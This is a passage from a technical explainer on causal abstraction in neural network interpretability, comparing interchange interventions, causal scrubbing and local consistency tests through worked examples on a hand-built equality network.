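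The definition does not require π to be simple. Suppose we assign the equality network's entire first hidden layer to a single variable B, and let π run the rest of the network to find B's value. The description "compute the answer, then copy it" is then a constructive abstraction of the network. The same construction works for any layer through which all the information passes. Interventions therefore do not exclude the earlier example of a map that finishes the computation. The claim about B1 and B2 is more informative, because each variable needs its own group of units and the two have to combine in the right way.

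### Checking the equality network by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard's network turns the four inputs into an output by multiplying by a matrix and applying ReLU, three times over. With the inputs as a row of four numbers, the matrices are:

```
W1 =   1  -1   0   0      W2 =   1  -1   1   0      W3 =   1
      -1   1   0   0             1  -1   1   0             1
       0   0   1  -1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
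       0   0  -1   1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
```

The corrected minus signs in W3 match the formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*. That formula subtracts (1 − ε) times the difference within each pair, where ε is small (0.01 here).

The first hidden layer has units H1 to H4. The description assigns H1 and H2 to B1, H3 and H4 to B2, and the output unit to C. It leaves the second hidden layer unassigned. B1 is 1 if H1 equals H2, B2 is 1 if H3 equals H4, and C is 1 (yes) if the output is 0 or less.

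The first two rows of W2 are identical, and so are the last two. The rest of the network therefore depends only on the sums p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4, and the output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | Number of inputs | p | q | Value before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
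| Match | Differ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Match | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Differ | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

All 16 answers are right. We test an intervention on the input 1, 0, 1, 1. H1 is 1, the other three units are 0, and the output is 0.01, which means no. In the algorithm, setting B1 to 1 would change the answer to yes, because the second pair matches. In the network, we replace H1 and H2 together with their values on an input whose first pair matches, which are both 0. This is an interchange intervention, the standard way to test such claims. The sum p falls to 0 and the output becomes 0, which means yes.

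The same four cases settle every intervention of this kind. Inputs of 0 and 1 can give H1 and H2 the values 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. For each of the 16 inputs, we can leave these two units alone or set them to any of the three combinations, and we have the same four options for H3 and H4. That makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations of an input and an intervention. In all of them, p is 0 if B1 is 1 and 1 if B1 is 0, and q is related to B2 in the same way. One of the four rows therefore always applies, and the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. (Setting the output unit as well adds nothing to check, because no other unit depends on it.)

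### Where the match breaks

Suppose that, on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, someone replaces only H2 with its value on the input 0, 1, 1, 1. H2 becomes 1, and H1 is still 1. The two values in the first pair differ from each other in both inputs, but H1 and H2 are now equal. This produces the mismatch described earlier, where the algorithm predicts yes but the network outputs 0.02, which means no.

No input can produce this state, because A1 − A2 and A2 − A1 cannot both be positive. It is an off-distribution activation that arose from changing half of a group, which is one reason the definition covers only interventions on complete groups. But setting H1 and H2 together to 1 has the same result, so for the claim to hold, we also have to leave π undefined for this state.

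We could instead use a map that sets B1 to 1 only when H1 and H2 are both 0, rather than whenever they are equal. On ordinary inputs at least one of H1 and H2 is 0, so the two maps agree. But if an intervention sets both units to 1, the new map sets B1 to 0, and the network's answer of no matches the algorithm's. We therefore cannot choose between the two maps by looking only at ordinary inputs, even though the maps make different predictions about interventions.

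The match can also fail without any intervention on the hidden units. The network accepts any real numbers, so the objects in one pair can differ much more than those in the other. On the input 1, 0, 0.001, 0, both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes. But p is 1 and q is 0.001, so the output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001 = 0.00801, which means no. If p is larger than q, the value before the last ReLU is 0.01p − 1.99q, which is positive whenever p is more than 199 times q. Changing the map for B1 does not fix this, because the network's answer is itself wrong.

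To claim an abstraction, we therefore have to specify the inputs it covers, the groups of units that may change, and the values they may take. For this network, we can claim that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction for inputs of 0 and 1, provided we set H1 and H2 together, and H3 and H4 together, to values that such inputs produce. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this kind of restriction in a footnote, where they say that constructive abstraction concerns interventions constrained by what happens on actual inputs. But their equality test for B1 applies to any two numbers, which, taken literally, would make their claim false.

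*Causal Abstraction* is more explicit about its larger network. Each input consists of four objects, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and two real numbers represent each shape. If we add the differences in both numbers, any two shapes are about 1.3 to 1.6 apart, so the distances are similar. The maps for the two intermediate variables are defined only for activations that at least one of the 81 possible inputs produces. Within this domain, code confirms the match for 81 ordinary runs, 81² (6,561) interventions that take values from one other input, and 81³ (531,441) that take them from two. These checks cover every case for the three shapes, but they don't cover a fourth shape or any other activations.

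A claim about a narrow domain is easier to establish but less useful. A researcher who wants to predict a network's answers on familiar inputs may not care about states that no input produces. But an engineer who edits the network or disables part of it may well create such states, and would need a description that still holds in them.

### Changing variables before grouping them

Grouping works for the equality network because its designers gave each variable its own units. Training usually spreads a variable over many units, each of which also helps to encode others. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a small model of the logical "and", which outputs 1 if two inputs X1 and X2 are both 1. Between the inputs and the output, the model stores them in two units, Y1 and Y2, after rotating them by 20 degrees:

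- Y1 = 0.94 × X1 + 0.34 × X2
- Y2 = −0.34 × X1 + 0.94 × X2

If both inputs are 1, Y1 is 1.28 and Y2 is 0.60. If X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, Y1 is 0.34 and Y2 is 0.94. Changing the stored copy of X1 therefore means changing both units. If we transfer only Y1 from the second case to the first, Y1 is 0.34 and Y2 is 0.60. Rotating this back gives stored inputs of about 0.12 and 0.68, which correspond to no actual input. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates X1 from X2, which no grouping of Y1 and Y2 does.

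A translation is an invertible change of variables like this one. Because it loses no information, it determines a new causal model with the same behaviour. To compute the new variables, we convert their current values back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms and convert the results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any translation is an exact transformation if we choose the low-level operations to match hard interventions on the new variables. A translation that acts on a network's activations is called an alignment map.

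These low-level operations can be complicated. In the earlier circuit, D1 compares A1 with A2, D2 computes the entire answer directly from the inputs, and C copies D2, so setting D1 doesn't affect the output. We can still translate this circuit into the obvious algorithm by letting B1 be D1 and B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2. To set B1 to 1, we hold D1 at 1 and replace D2's mechanism with a comparison of A3 and A4. (Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this operation as setting B1 to 0, but it sets B1 to 1.) If we have already set B2, we have to make D2 a constant instead.

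Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation with grouping. Given a class of permitted translations, a description H is an abstraction under translation of a system L if some translation in the class turns L into a model that has H as a constructive abstraction. They propose this as the definition of implementing a computation. The definition relates two mathematical models, so applying it to a brain first requires a causal model of the brain.

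Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that one advantage of such an abstraction is complete control. For every question about what would happen if B1 had a different value, some operation on the system produces the predicted result. These operations are also modular, so we can change one variable and leave the others as they were. But in the example with D1 and D2, the circuit has no separate variable that compares A3 with A4 until the intervention creates one. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people would deny that this circuit carries out the obvious algorithm, but they accept it as an implementation if the class of translations is wide enough. They suggest that the reluctance is really about whether the description is a good explanation.

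Whether an algorithm fits a network therefore depends heavily on the class of translations allowed. In a network trained to solve the equality task, Geiger and co-workers found no grouping of units that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after applying a learned rotation to a hidden layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translations are unrestricted, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

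### Transforming mechanisms in general

Earlier theories of causal abstraction considered interventions that replace a mechanism outright, either with a constant or with another function. Neither kind can change just one of several variables that share the same units. *Causal Abstraction* therefore introduces interventionals, which are functions from old mechanisms to new ones. An interventional can use what the old mechanism would have computed, for example to reverse a yes-or-no answer, or to change the last digit of a number to 7 and keep the other digits.

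This allows almost any alteration of a model, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues look for families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions. Two properties are enough: operations on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two operations target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one. Reversing an answer lacks the second property, since doing it twice restores the original answer. Setting individual digits of a number has both properties. Setting the last digit to 7 and the one before it to 3 gives the same result in either order, and setting the last digit again overrides the 7. Each digit therefore acts as a separate variable, even though they are all part of one number.

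A family with these properties is an intervention algebra, and it corresponds exactly to the hard interventions on some set of variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this to define what interpretability researchers mean by the separate features of a network. Features are variables that a translation makes available and that we can change independently in this sense. Single units and perpendicular directions in a layer both qualify.

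Many researchers assume that directions are always enough to encode causal variables, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question. They cite a counterexample from small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes the symbol, and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

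### Patching, ablation and autoencoders in one language

*Causal Abstraction* restates many interpretability methods as claims that some small causal model is an abstraction of a network. These small models differ in how much of the network's internals they describe. Methods that use only behaviour correspond to a model with two variables, an input and an output. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near a given input. Two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation, even if they work differently inside. LIME's designers regard this independence from internals as an advantage, but it means LIME cannot distinguish the obvious algorithm from the lookup table.

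Activation patching replaces activations inside a network, usually with those from another input, though some researchers also use the term for setting activations to zero. In its usual form, patching can test a chain of three variables, in which the input affects a hidden state, which affects the output. If replacing the hidden state always reproduces the full effect of changing the input, the chain needs no direct arrow from input to output. In the equality network, H1 and H2 carry the full effect of any change to the first pair. Path patching refines the method to test individual connections, by letting a change reach only selected later units while holding others at their original values.

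Ablation disables part of a network, for example by setting activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. In the corresponding three-variable model, the output depends on the input and on a switch that records whether the part is disabled. The model has no variable for the concept that the part supposedly encodes. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept but not how.

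Ablation reveals little about the equality network. If we set H1 and H2 to zero, the network acts as though the first pair always matched, so it fails on the 8 inputs where that pair differs. If we instead set each unit to 0.25, its average over the 16 inputs, then p is 0.5. The output is 0.005 if the second pair matches and 0 if it differs, just as if the first pair always differed, so the network fails on the other 8 inputs. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the two ablations have opposite effects, because both halve it. The second also puts the units into a state that no input of zeros and ones produces, and the published map wrongly classifies that state as a match because the two values are equal.

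Sparse autoencoders address the earlier problem of finding variables to intervene on. A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks. The encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and the decoder converts the list back. Researchers train the pair without specifying which concepts to look for, so they need another method to match the features with an algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* would count the pair as a translation if the decoder recovered the activations perfectly, but in practice the recovery is never perfect. Anyone who changes a feature and decodes the result therefore also introduces the reconstruction error into the network, and has to separate the error's effect from the effect of changing the feature.

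## Choosing a test: interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and local consistency

Checking constructive abstraction requires comparing all the high-level variables after every permitted intervention. On a network of realistic size, researchers can't run all the interventions, and they usually haven't written down the functions π that read the variables off the activations. They therefore use weaker tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as the two popular ones. A third test applies Jenner's commuting condition to one node of the network at a time. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the three in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* and showed that a description can pass one and fail another.

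### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention gives part of a network a value that the network would itself have produced on another input. To test a description this way, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables and the parts of the network that supposedly encode them.
2. Draw a base input, and a source input for each chosen variable.
3. Run the network on each source and record the activations of the corresponding part. Run the description on the same source and record the value of the variable.
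4. Run both on the base input, with the recorded values in place of the usual ones.
5. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the source is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is how often the two outputs agree without intervention.

The procedure never uses π. We can test the claim that H1 and H2 encode B1 without saying how, because running both systems on the same source produces matching interventions. But without π we cannot translate the network's intermediate activations after the swap, so we can compare only the outputs, which both systems express in the same terms. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA on this ground, because the score depends on the description's variables, mechanisms and graph only through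 the output they produce. The paper also objects that researchers must propose a complete algorithm before studying the network, which limits the method to tasks where one is available.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) provides a theoretical counterpart to restricting the swaps to values that the network produces. It defines an "interchange abstraction" as a constructive abstraction that need only hold for states arising from the low-level model. The earlier claim about the equality network is an example, because it covers only values that inputs of 0 and 1 produce.

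### Three assignments for one variable

We can compute IIA exactly for the hand-built equality network. If we intervene on B1 alone and draw the base and the source independently from the 16 inputs, there are 256 equally likely pairs. After the swap, the algorithm takes B1 from the source and B2 from the base, and outputs yes if they are equal.

If we assign H1 and H2 to B1, the network agrees on all 256 pairs, so IIA is 1. If we assign only H1, the swap leaves H2 at its value on the base input. The sum p = H1 + H2 then combines one number from each input:

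| First pair of the base | Source's first pair matches (8 inputs) | Source's first pair is 1, 0 (4 inputs) | Source's first pair is 0, 1 (4 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches (8 inputs) | p = 0, right | p = 1, right | p = 0, wrong |
| 1, 0 (4 inputs) | p = 0, right | p = 1, right | p = 0, wrong |
| 0, 1 (4 inputs) | p = 1, wrong | p = 2, right | p = 1, right |

The three wrong cells contain 8 × 4, 4 × 4 and 4 × 8 pairs, which makes 80. The network therefore agrees on 176 of 256 pairs, and IIA is 11/16, or about 0.69.

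If we assign H3 and H4 to B1, the swap changes the wrong comparison. The network outputs yes if B1 on the base equals B2 on the source, while the algorithm outputs yes if B1 on the source equals B2 on the base. These conditions are independent and each holds half the time, so they agree on 128 pairs and IIA is 1/2.

A unit with no effect on the output would also score 1/2. Swapping its value leaves the network's answer unchanged, which is right whenever the base and the source have the same B1. Splitting the pairs according to the algorithm's prediction separates this case from the wrong comparison:

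| Units assigned to B1 | Correct when the answer should change (of 128) | Correct when the answer should stay the same (of 128) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| H1 alone | 64 | 112 | 11/16 |
| H3 and H4 | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |
| A unit with no effect | 0 | 128 | 1/2 |

The score of 11/16 is therefore higher than an irrelevant unit would get, which is evidence that H1 has something to do with B1. Here the algorithm is exactly right and only the assignment is incomplete, so the score doesn't mean that the network follows the algorithm 69% of the time, or that 69% of the algorithm is correct. Someone who saw only the score could not tell this case from one in which the assignment was correct and the algorithm was slightly wrong.

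The score also depends on how the network handles states that no input produces. In the cell with p = 2, the later layers happen to treat a sum of 2 like a sum of 1. Another network might answer yes only if p and q are equal. It would give the same answers on all 16 inputs and after every swap of H1 and H2 together, but H1 alone would score 21/32 instead of 22/32.

A perfect score can also result from gaps in the data. If the data never included 0, 1 as a first pair, H2 would always be 0 and H1 alone would score 1. More generally, *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

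Researchers regularly use interchange interventions on language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses IIA to test whether a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same kind of swap to diagnose where a description of a language model fails. In both, the researchers must first learn which directions in the activations to swap.

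### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis through what it implies doesn't matter. If B1 is all that the output needs to know about the first pair, we should be able to replace H1 and H2 with their values on any input that has the same B1. And if a unit has no role in the hypothesis, we should be able to take its value from any input at all. The test makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output:

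1. Draw a reference input and start at the output node.
2. Look at each node that feeds into the current one. If the hypothesis gives it a role, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on the corresponding high-level variable. Then repeat this step at that node, with the new input as the reference.
3. If the hypothesis gives the node no role, take its activation on a random input. All such nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
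4. On reaching the network's inputs, compute forwards again from the values collected.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average result with that of the untouched network.

For the reference input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is no. We treat H1 and H2 as one node and H3 and H4 as another. The method allows this because researchers may redraw a network's graph as long as the new graph computes the same function. For the first node we need an input whose first two values differ, such as 0, 1, 0, 0. For the second we need an input whose last two values match, such as 1, 1, 0, 0. Then p is 1 and q is 0, and the output is 0.01, as before. Since p depends only on B1 and q only on B2, no permitted replacement changes any answer, so the network's accuracy stays at 100%.

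If the hypothesis says that H1 alone encodes B1 and that H2 is irrelevant, H2 gets its value from a random input. Accuracy drops to 11/16, the same number as before, because here too H1 and H2 come from unrelated inputs. Redwood Research reports such results on a different scale, on which 100% is the performance of the untouched network and 0% is its performance when someone shuffles the correct answers. Shuffling gives an accuracy of 1/2 on this task, so 11/16 would become 37.5% if we applied the scale to accuracy. (Redwood Research applied it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.)

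In causal scrubbing, researchers run the high-level description only to find inputs that give a variable the same value, and never intervene on it. Geiger and colleagues therefore class causal scrubbing as an ablation method, which tests whether parts of a network are enough for a behaviour. One benefit is that the description's output can be of a different type from the network's. For example, a hypothesis about a continuous loss can use yes-or-no variables.

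#### Unrolling the graph

Step 2 handles every path through the network separately. Suppose an input X feeds into V and W, V also feeds into W, and both V and W feed into the output Z. Three paths lead from X to Z: through V, through W, and through V and then W. In the original graph V has only one value at a time, so however we replace V and W, Z depends on at most two different inputs. Causal scrubbing in effect unrolls the graph into a tree, in which Z and W each have their own copy of V. The two copies can take their values from different inputs, and W can combine its copy of V with a third input.

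The equality network also branches this way, because its second layer uses p and q several times. In the tree, each second-layer unit has its own copies of H1 to H4. An algorithm that follows the steps above doesn't need to build the tree, because it visits each path in turn.

Shlegeris later considered whether a simpler test would have worked, and thought it would not. The aim was to score a whole explanation with a single number, and he saw no way to do that without applying every intervention at once.

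#### What scrubbing found in small transformers

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, supply the information the output needs. Two heads were thought to check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equally many of each kind, and the third to check that no closing parenthesis comes too early. Two further claims described how the heads make these checks. The scrubbed network kept 88% of its performance with one of these claims added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. Testing the full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

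The team also studied induction in a two-layer language model. Induction means predicting that a word will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. A simple version of the standard explanation recovered 35% of the performance, and a version that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%.

A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it tends to score lower. The drop from 88% to 72% therefore doesn't mean that the 88% hypothesis was better, since it was also less specific. Counting more of the network as important can also raise a hypothesis's score, as it did for the induction hypothesis, although in that case the added paths were also a discovery about the model.

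#### Resampling, zeros and averages

When people say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that the network doesn't need the component's value to come from the current input, though it may well need a typical value there. Redwood Research tests this claim by taking replacement values from other inputs. Setting the component to zero or to its average tests a different claim, because it can put the network in states it never normally enters.

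The equality network shows how much this can matter. The last two units of its second layer hold p and q, and the output unit subtracts 0.99 times each of them from |p − q|. If we set both to zero, the output is |p − q|, and all 16 answers are still right. If we set both to their average of 0.5, the output is 0 or 0.01, and all 16 are still right. But if we copy both from a random input, one answer in eight is wrong on average. The errors occur when exactly one pair differs in the reference input and both pairs differ in the random input, because 1 − 1.98 is negative and the network's answer is then yes.

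The network could do without the two units on these inputs, which is useful to know for a researcher who wants to shrink it. But the network does use them, and it relies on their agreeing with the other two, so a description of how it works needs to include them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the same gap in trained language models. The researchers drew on causal scrubbing but validated their circuits with averages, because in early results even one of scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the outcome of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and researchers often leave these choices implicit.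 Researchers should state all three when they report a score.

#### Known faults and the attempts to revise it

Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs that agree exactly on a variable. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of open parentheses in a string, few inputs may agree exactly, which leaves few swaps to test. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, so that activations can also be swapped between inputs that nearly agree. Redwood had not settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the test in its 2022 form.

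The test also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, since both permit the same swaps. It can also make an incomplete hypothesis look complete. Suppose a network applies a rule of thumb and has a second circuit that suppresses the rule where it would mislead. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only hurts performance. If a hypothesis leaves out this circuit, the test scrambles the circuit's activity, which may improve the score and hide the omission. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes the scrubbed result most, which can reveal that something important is missing.

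Few people adopted the method. Shlegeris thought this was because it was annoying to implement, it made explanations look bad (rightly, in his opinion), and the field lacked interest in checking whether explanations are faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used it with some success on toy models, and that a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

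### Local consistency

A locally consistent abstraction has to match the network one step at a time. For a given node, let m be the activations that feed into it, g the function by which the network computes it, and f the function by which the description computes the corresponding variable. The condition is

τ(g(m)) = f(τ(m)),

where τ translates network values into high-level values, with a separate map for each node. This is Jenner's commuting condition again, with a node in place of a complete memory state. The test has four steps:

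1. Choose a map for every node that the description mentions, or learn one. The map for the output must leave it unchanged, since otherwise a map that sent every output to the same value would let any description pass.
2. Take the activations that feed into a node, either from a single input or from a separate input for each.
3. Compute the node and translate the result. Then translate the activations first and compute the high-level variable from them. Compare the two.
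4. Do this for every node and add up the errors.

In practice a hypothesis seldom comes with maps, so Jenner and his co-authors would accept a description if any maps make it work.

For the equality network, we count the final conversion of the output into yes or no as part of the network. B1 then needs four checks, one for each combination of A1 and A2, and B2 needs four more. C needs nine, because each of the two pairs of hidden units can take three combinations of values. These 17 checks settle the same claim as the 256 combinations of inputs and interventions, because they cover every step that any of those combinations can involve. Jenner and colleagues note that local consistency implies the full causal condition if it holds exactly and on all possible values. Differences between local and global tests come from checking only a sample or accepting approximate agreement.

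### Descriptions on which the tests disagree

Every description that meets the full causal condition also passes the local test and scores 1 on interchange interventions. Jenner and colleagues think that no other implications hold between the methods, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. The main cases are these:

| Description | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
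|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented circuit with no effect on the output | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Copies every value and computes nothing | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| Mentions only one of two identical circuits | Reject | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Splits five identical nodes into three different roles | Accept if we swap one node at a time | Rejects | Rejects |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
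| Repeats a chaotic simulation with less precise numbers | Large error | Large error | Small error |

#### Invented circuits

Suppose we add a spare unit to the equality network that copies A1 and feeds into nothing. We also add a variable to the algorithm that compares A1 with A3 and has no effect on the answer, and we claim that the spare unit encodes this variable. Swapping the values of the unit and the variable doesn't change the output of either system, so IIA remains 1. Causal scrubbing finds no change either. But the spare unit has the same value on the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0, whereas A1 equals A3 only on the first. No map can take the unit's single value to two different values of the variable, so the local test rejects the claim. This mismatch also rules out an abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' theory, but comparing outputs doesn't reveal it.

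In the extreme case, both outputs are constant and the description can contain any circuit. We might exclude idle parts in advance by preferring simpler descriptions. Jenner and colleagues did not know whether that would completely solve the problem.

#### The description that copies everything

A description trivially passes causal scrubbing if it has one node for every node of the network and each simply stores everything it receives. Two inputs agree on such a node only if they agree on everything that feeds into it, so no swap allowed by causal scrubbing can change an activation, and the network's behaviour is fully preserved. The other tests also compare what the description computes with what the network computes, and this description never computes an answer.

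A causal scrubbing user who read the comparison replied that the method's restriction to swaps that leave the description unchanged was not fundamental, but that nobody had yet written up an extension that removes it. Until someone does, a high score needs to be reported with a measure of how much the hypothesis allowed the test to replace.

#### Duplicated circuits

Suppose a network contains two copies of the equality circuit and averages their outputs. If either copy outputs no, the average is positive, so the network outputs yes only if both copies do. Suppose also that a description of the network includes only the first copy. If we take all activations from one input, the copies always agree and the description passes every local check. Interchange interventions reveal the omission, because when a swap in the first copy should change a no to a yes, the second copy still outputs no and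 so does the network. This happens on 64 of the 256 pairs, so IIA is 3/4.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the claim. An engineer who disables the first copy needs to know about the second, because most of the behaviour will survive. If we care only about ordinary inputs, the second copy is less obviously important, and Jenner admits being confused about what "important" should mean in that case.

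The local test can also miss errors about parts that never vary in the data. Suppose A1 equals A2 in every input we have, and a description says that B1 is a constant. Replacing A1 alone with its value from another input can break the match and reverse the network's answer, which the description doesn't predict. The local test allows a map that sends both "match" and "differ" to the same constant. It then checks C using only values of H1 and H2 from ordinary inputs, where the first pair always matches, so it never tests how C responds to a mismatch in that pair.

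#### Five nodes and a majority vote

Early versions of the interchange test swapped one variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues gave an example that shows why this isn't enough. Each of a network's five nodes checks whether a number x lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. In the high-level description, two nodes check whether x is at least 5, two check whether x is at most 10, and one checks both. The output is yes if at least four of the five are true.

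After any single swap, both systems still give the right answer for the base input, so the false description scores 1. If the base input is between 5 and 10, at least four nodes remain true in each system. Otherwise, the network has at most one true node and the description has at most three.

Two swaps are enough to refute it. With a base input of 7, we replace the first two nodes with their values for 1. Both nodes become false in each system. Three true nodes remain, which is a majority but fewer than four, so the network outputs yes and the description outputs no.

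Causal scrubbing also rejects the description. Suppose x is 1, 7 or 18 with equal probability, so the network outputs yes a third of the time. When the reference input is 7, under the hypothesis, the test can replace the values of the first two nodes with their values on inputs 7 or 18, since both inputs are at least 5, and the values of the next two with their values on inputs 1 or 7. Each of these four nodes is true half the time and the fifth is always true, so at least three of the five are true in 11 of 16 cases. When the reference input is 1 or 18, the output stays no, so the overall share of yes outputs falls from 16/48 to 11/48.

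#### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing compares two averages, whereas the other tests compare results input by input. Suppose we claim that the equality network compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, which is the wrong pairing. Under this hypothesis, A2 doesn't affect H1 and H2, and A3 doesn't affect H3 and H4, so scrubbing replaces those values at random. The scrubbed network then outputs yes half the time on average. The untouched network also outputs yes on half of its inputs (8 of 16). If the quantity we track is the answer itself, the averages are equal and the false hypothesis passes.

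If we track whether the answer is correct, accuracy falls from 1 to 1/2 and the hypothesis fails. Redwood Research usually tracked the loss, which protects against this mistake. Tracking the loss doesn't protect against a scrubbed network that does better on some inputs and worse on others by the same total, so individual results are worth comparing too.

#### The double pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from another. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state soon grow large. Suppose a program simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the description is the same program with 32-bit numbers. Each step of the description is almost exactly right, so its error on the local test is small. After a long enough run, though, the two simulated pendulums are in completely different positions, and the description fails the tests that compare final outputs. Both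 results are accurate, so which one to rely on depends on the purpose. The local test is better for understanding the program, while predicting the pendulum's final position calls for a test that compares final outputs.

#### Does unrolling make the test stricter?

Jenner and colleagues describe unrolling as the one respect in which causal scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods, because it creates mixtures of inputs that swaps on the original graph can't. The reader who defended causal scrubbing thought instead that unrolling makes the method more expressive, because a hypothesis can specify that one attention head matters to a particular later head and to nothing else. Without separate copies of a node, a hypothesis can only specify whether the node matters, not which later nodes it matters to.

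The two points are compatible. Unrolling gives us more hypotheses to choose from, and once we have chosen one, it also exposes the network to more mixtures. The same reader also argued that there is no reason to treat a network's usual layout as the right one, so researchers should redraw the graph however suits their hypothesis. Jenner, who appears to have written the reply, agreed that unrolling adds expressiveness but worried that a hypothesis about an arbitrarily redrawn graph may no longer make a precise claim about the original computation.

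### What the tests cost

Because causal scrubbing follows every path separately, the time needed to compute a single scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. An explanation with 20 layers of two nodes each, where every node connects to both nodes in the next layer, has 40 nodes but 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. One could follow a random selection of paths instead, but Jenner and colleagues did not know whether that would preserve the extra strictness.

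Each interchange intervention on the ordinary graph takes time proportional to the size of the network and the description, but the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the number of variables, since we can swap any combination of them. A modest random sample seems good enough in practice, though nobody had shown how much of the benefit remains when we test only a sample.

Local checks also take time linear in the size of the two graphs once we have the maps. Finding the maps adds work, and in the worst case it is infeasible. Suppose a node in the network holds the input scrambled by a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and the description says that the node holds the original input. A correct map exists because the scrambled input keeps all the information, but finding the map would require reversing the permutation. Interchange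 interventions avoid this difficulty because they need no map. If simple linear maps are enough and the description is much smaller than the network, learning the maps may take a reasonable amount of computation.

### Matching the test to the purpose

Interchange interventions suit someone who plans to edit activations, provided they are done at the places and in the combinations that the edit will involve. The important result of an edit is its effect on the final output, which a local test doesn't measure. Causal scrubbing suits a claim that a certain circuit is all that matters for a behaviour, particularly if nobody can write down an algorithm that produces the network's exact outputs. Local consistency is better for a claim that every step in a description occurs, or for a long computation in which small errors build up.

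Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can reveal mechanisms missing from the high-level description, whereas the local test can reveal mechanisms in the description that the system lacks. The full causal condition tests for both. Jenner suggests that the details of the existing procedures are largely historical accidents and that researchers could combine them, for example by learning explicit maps and then checking the effects of interventions on every variable.

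We could also require a description to pass all the tests. This would make acceptable descriptions harder to find, and they might have to include so much of the network that they no longer simplified it. Jenner considered the benefits of each kind of strictness very poorly understood. We might hope that a description that holds under unusual mixtures of activations also holds on unfamiliar inputs, but he saw no strong reason to prefer any one of the methods for predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs.

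A test can be too strict for mechanistic anomaly detection. If a network uses a memorised answer for a few rare inputs, as in the earlier example, the detector needs a description that fits the ordinary mechanism but stops fitting when the network uses the memorised answer. A test that mixes activations from many inputs may happen to trigger the memorised answer, and it will then reject any description that omits it. A description that includes the memorised answer fits the rare inputs too, so the detector can't flag them.

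## Finding where a variable is encoded

We have to decide which activations to swap in an interchange intervention, even though we don't need a formula for reading the variable off them. In the hand-built equality network, B1 had two units of its own, but training rewards only the output, so it need not produce such an arrangement. If the rest of a network reads from and writes to a vector only through learned matrices, we can rotate the vector and adjust the matrices to undo the rotation without changing the outputs. Single coordinates of that vector therefore have no special status. This is nearly true of a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Networks may also represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition, so that each unit helps encode several features.

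Methods for locating variables rest on one of three assumptions about how a network encodes them:

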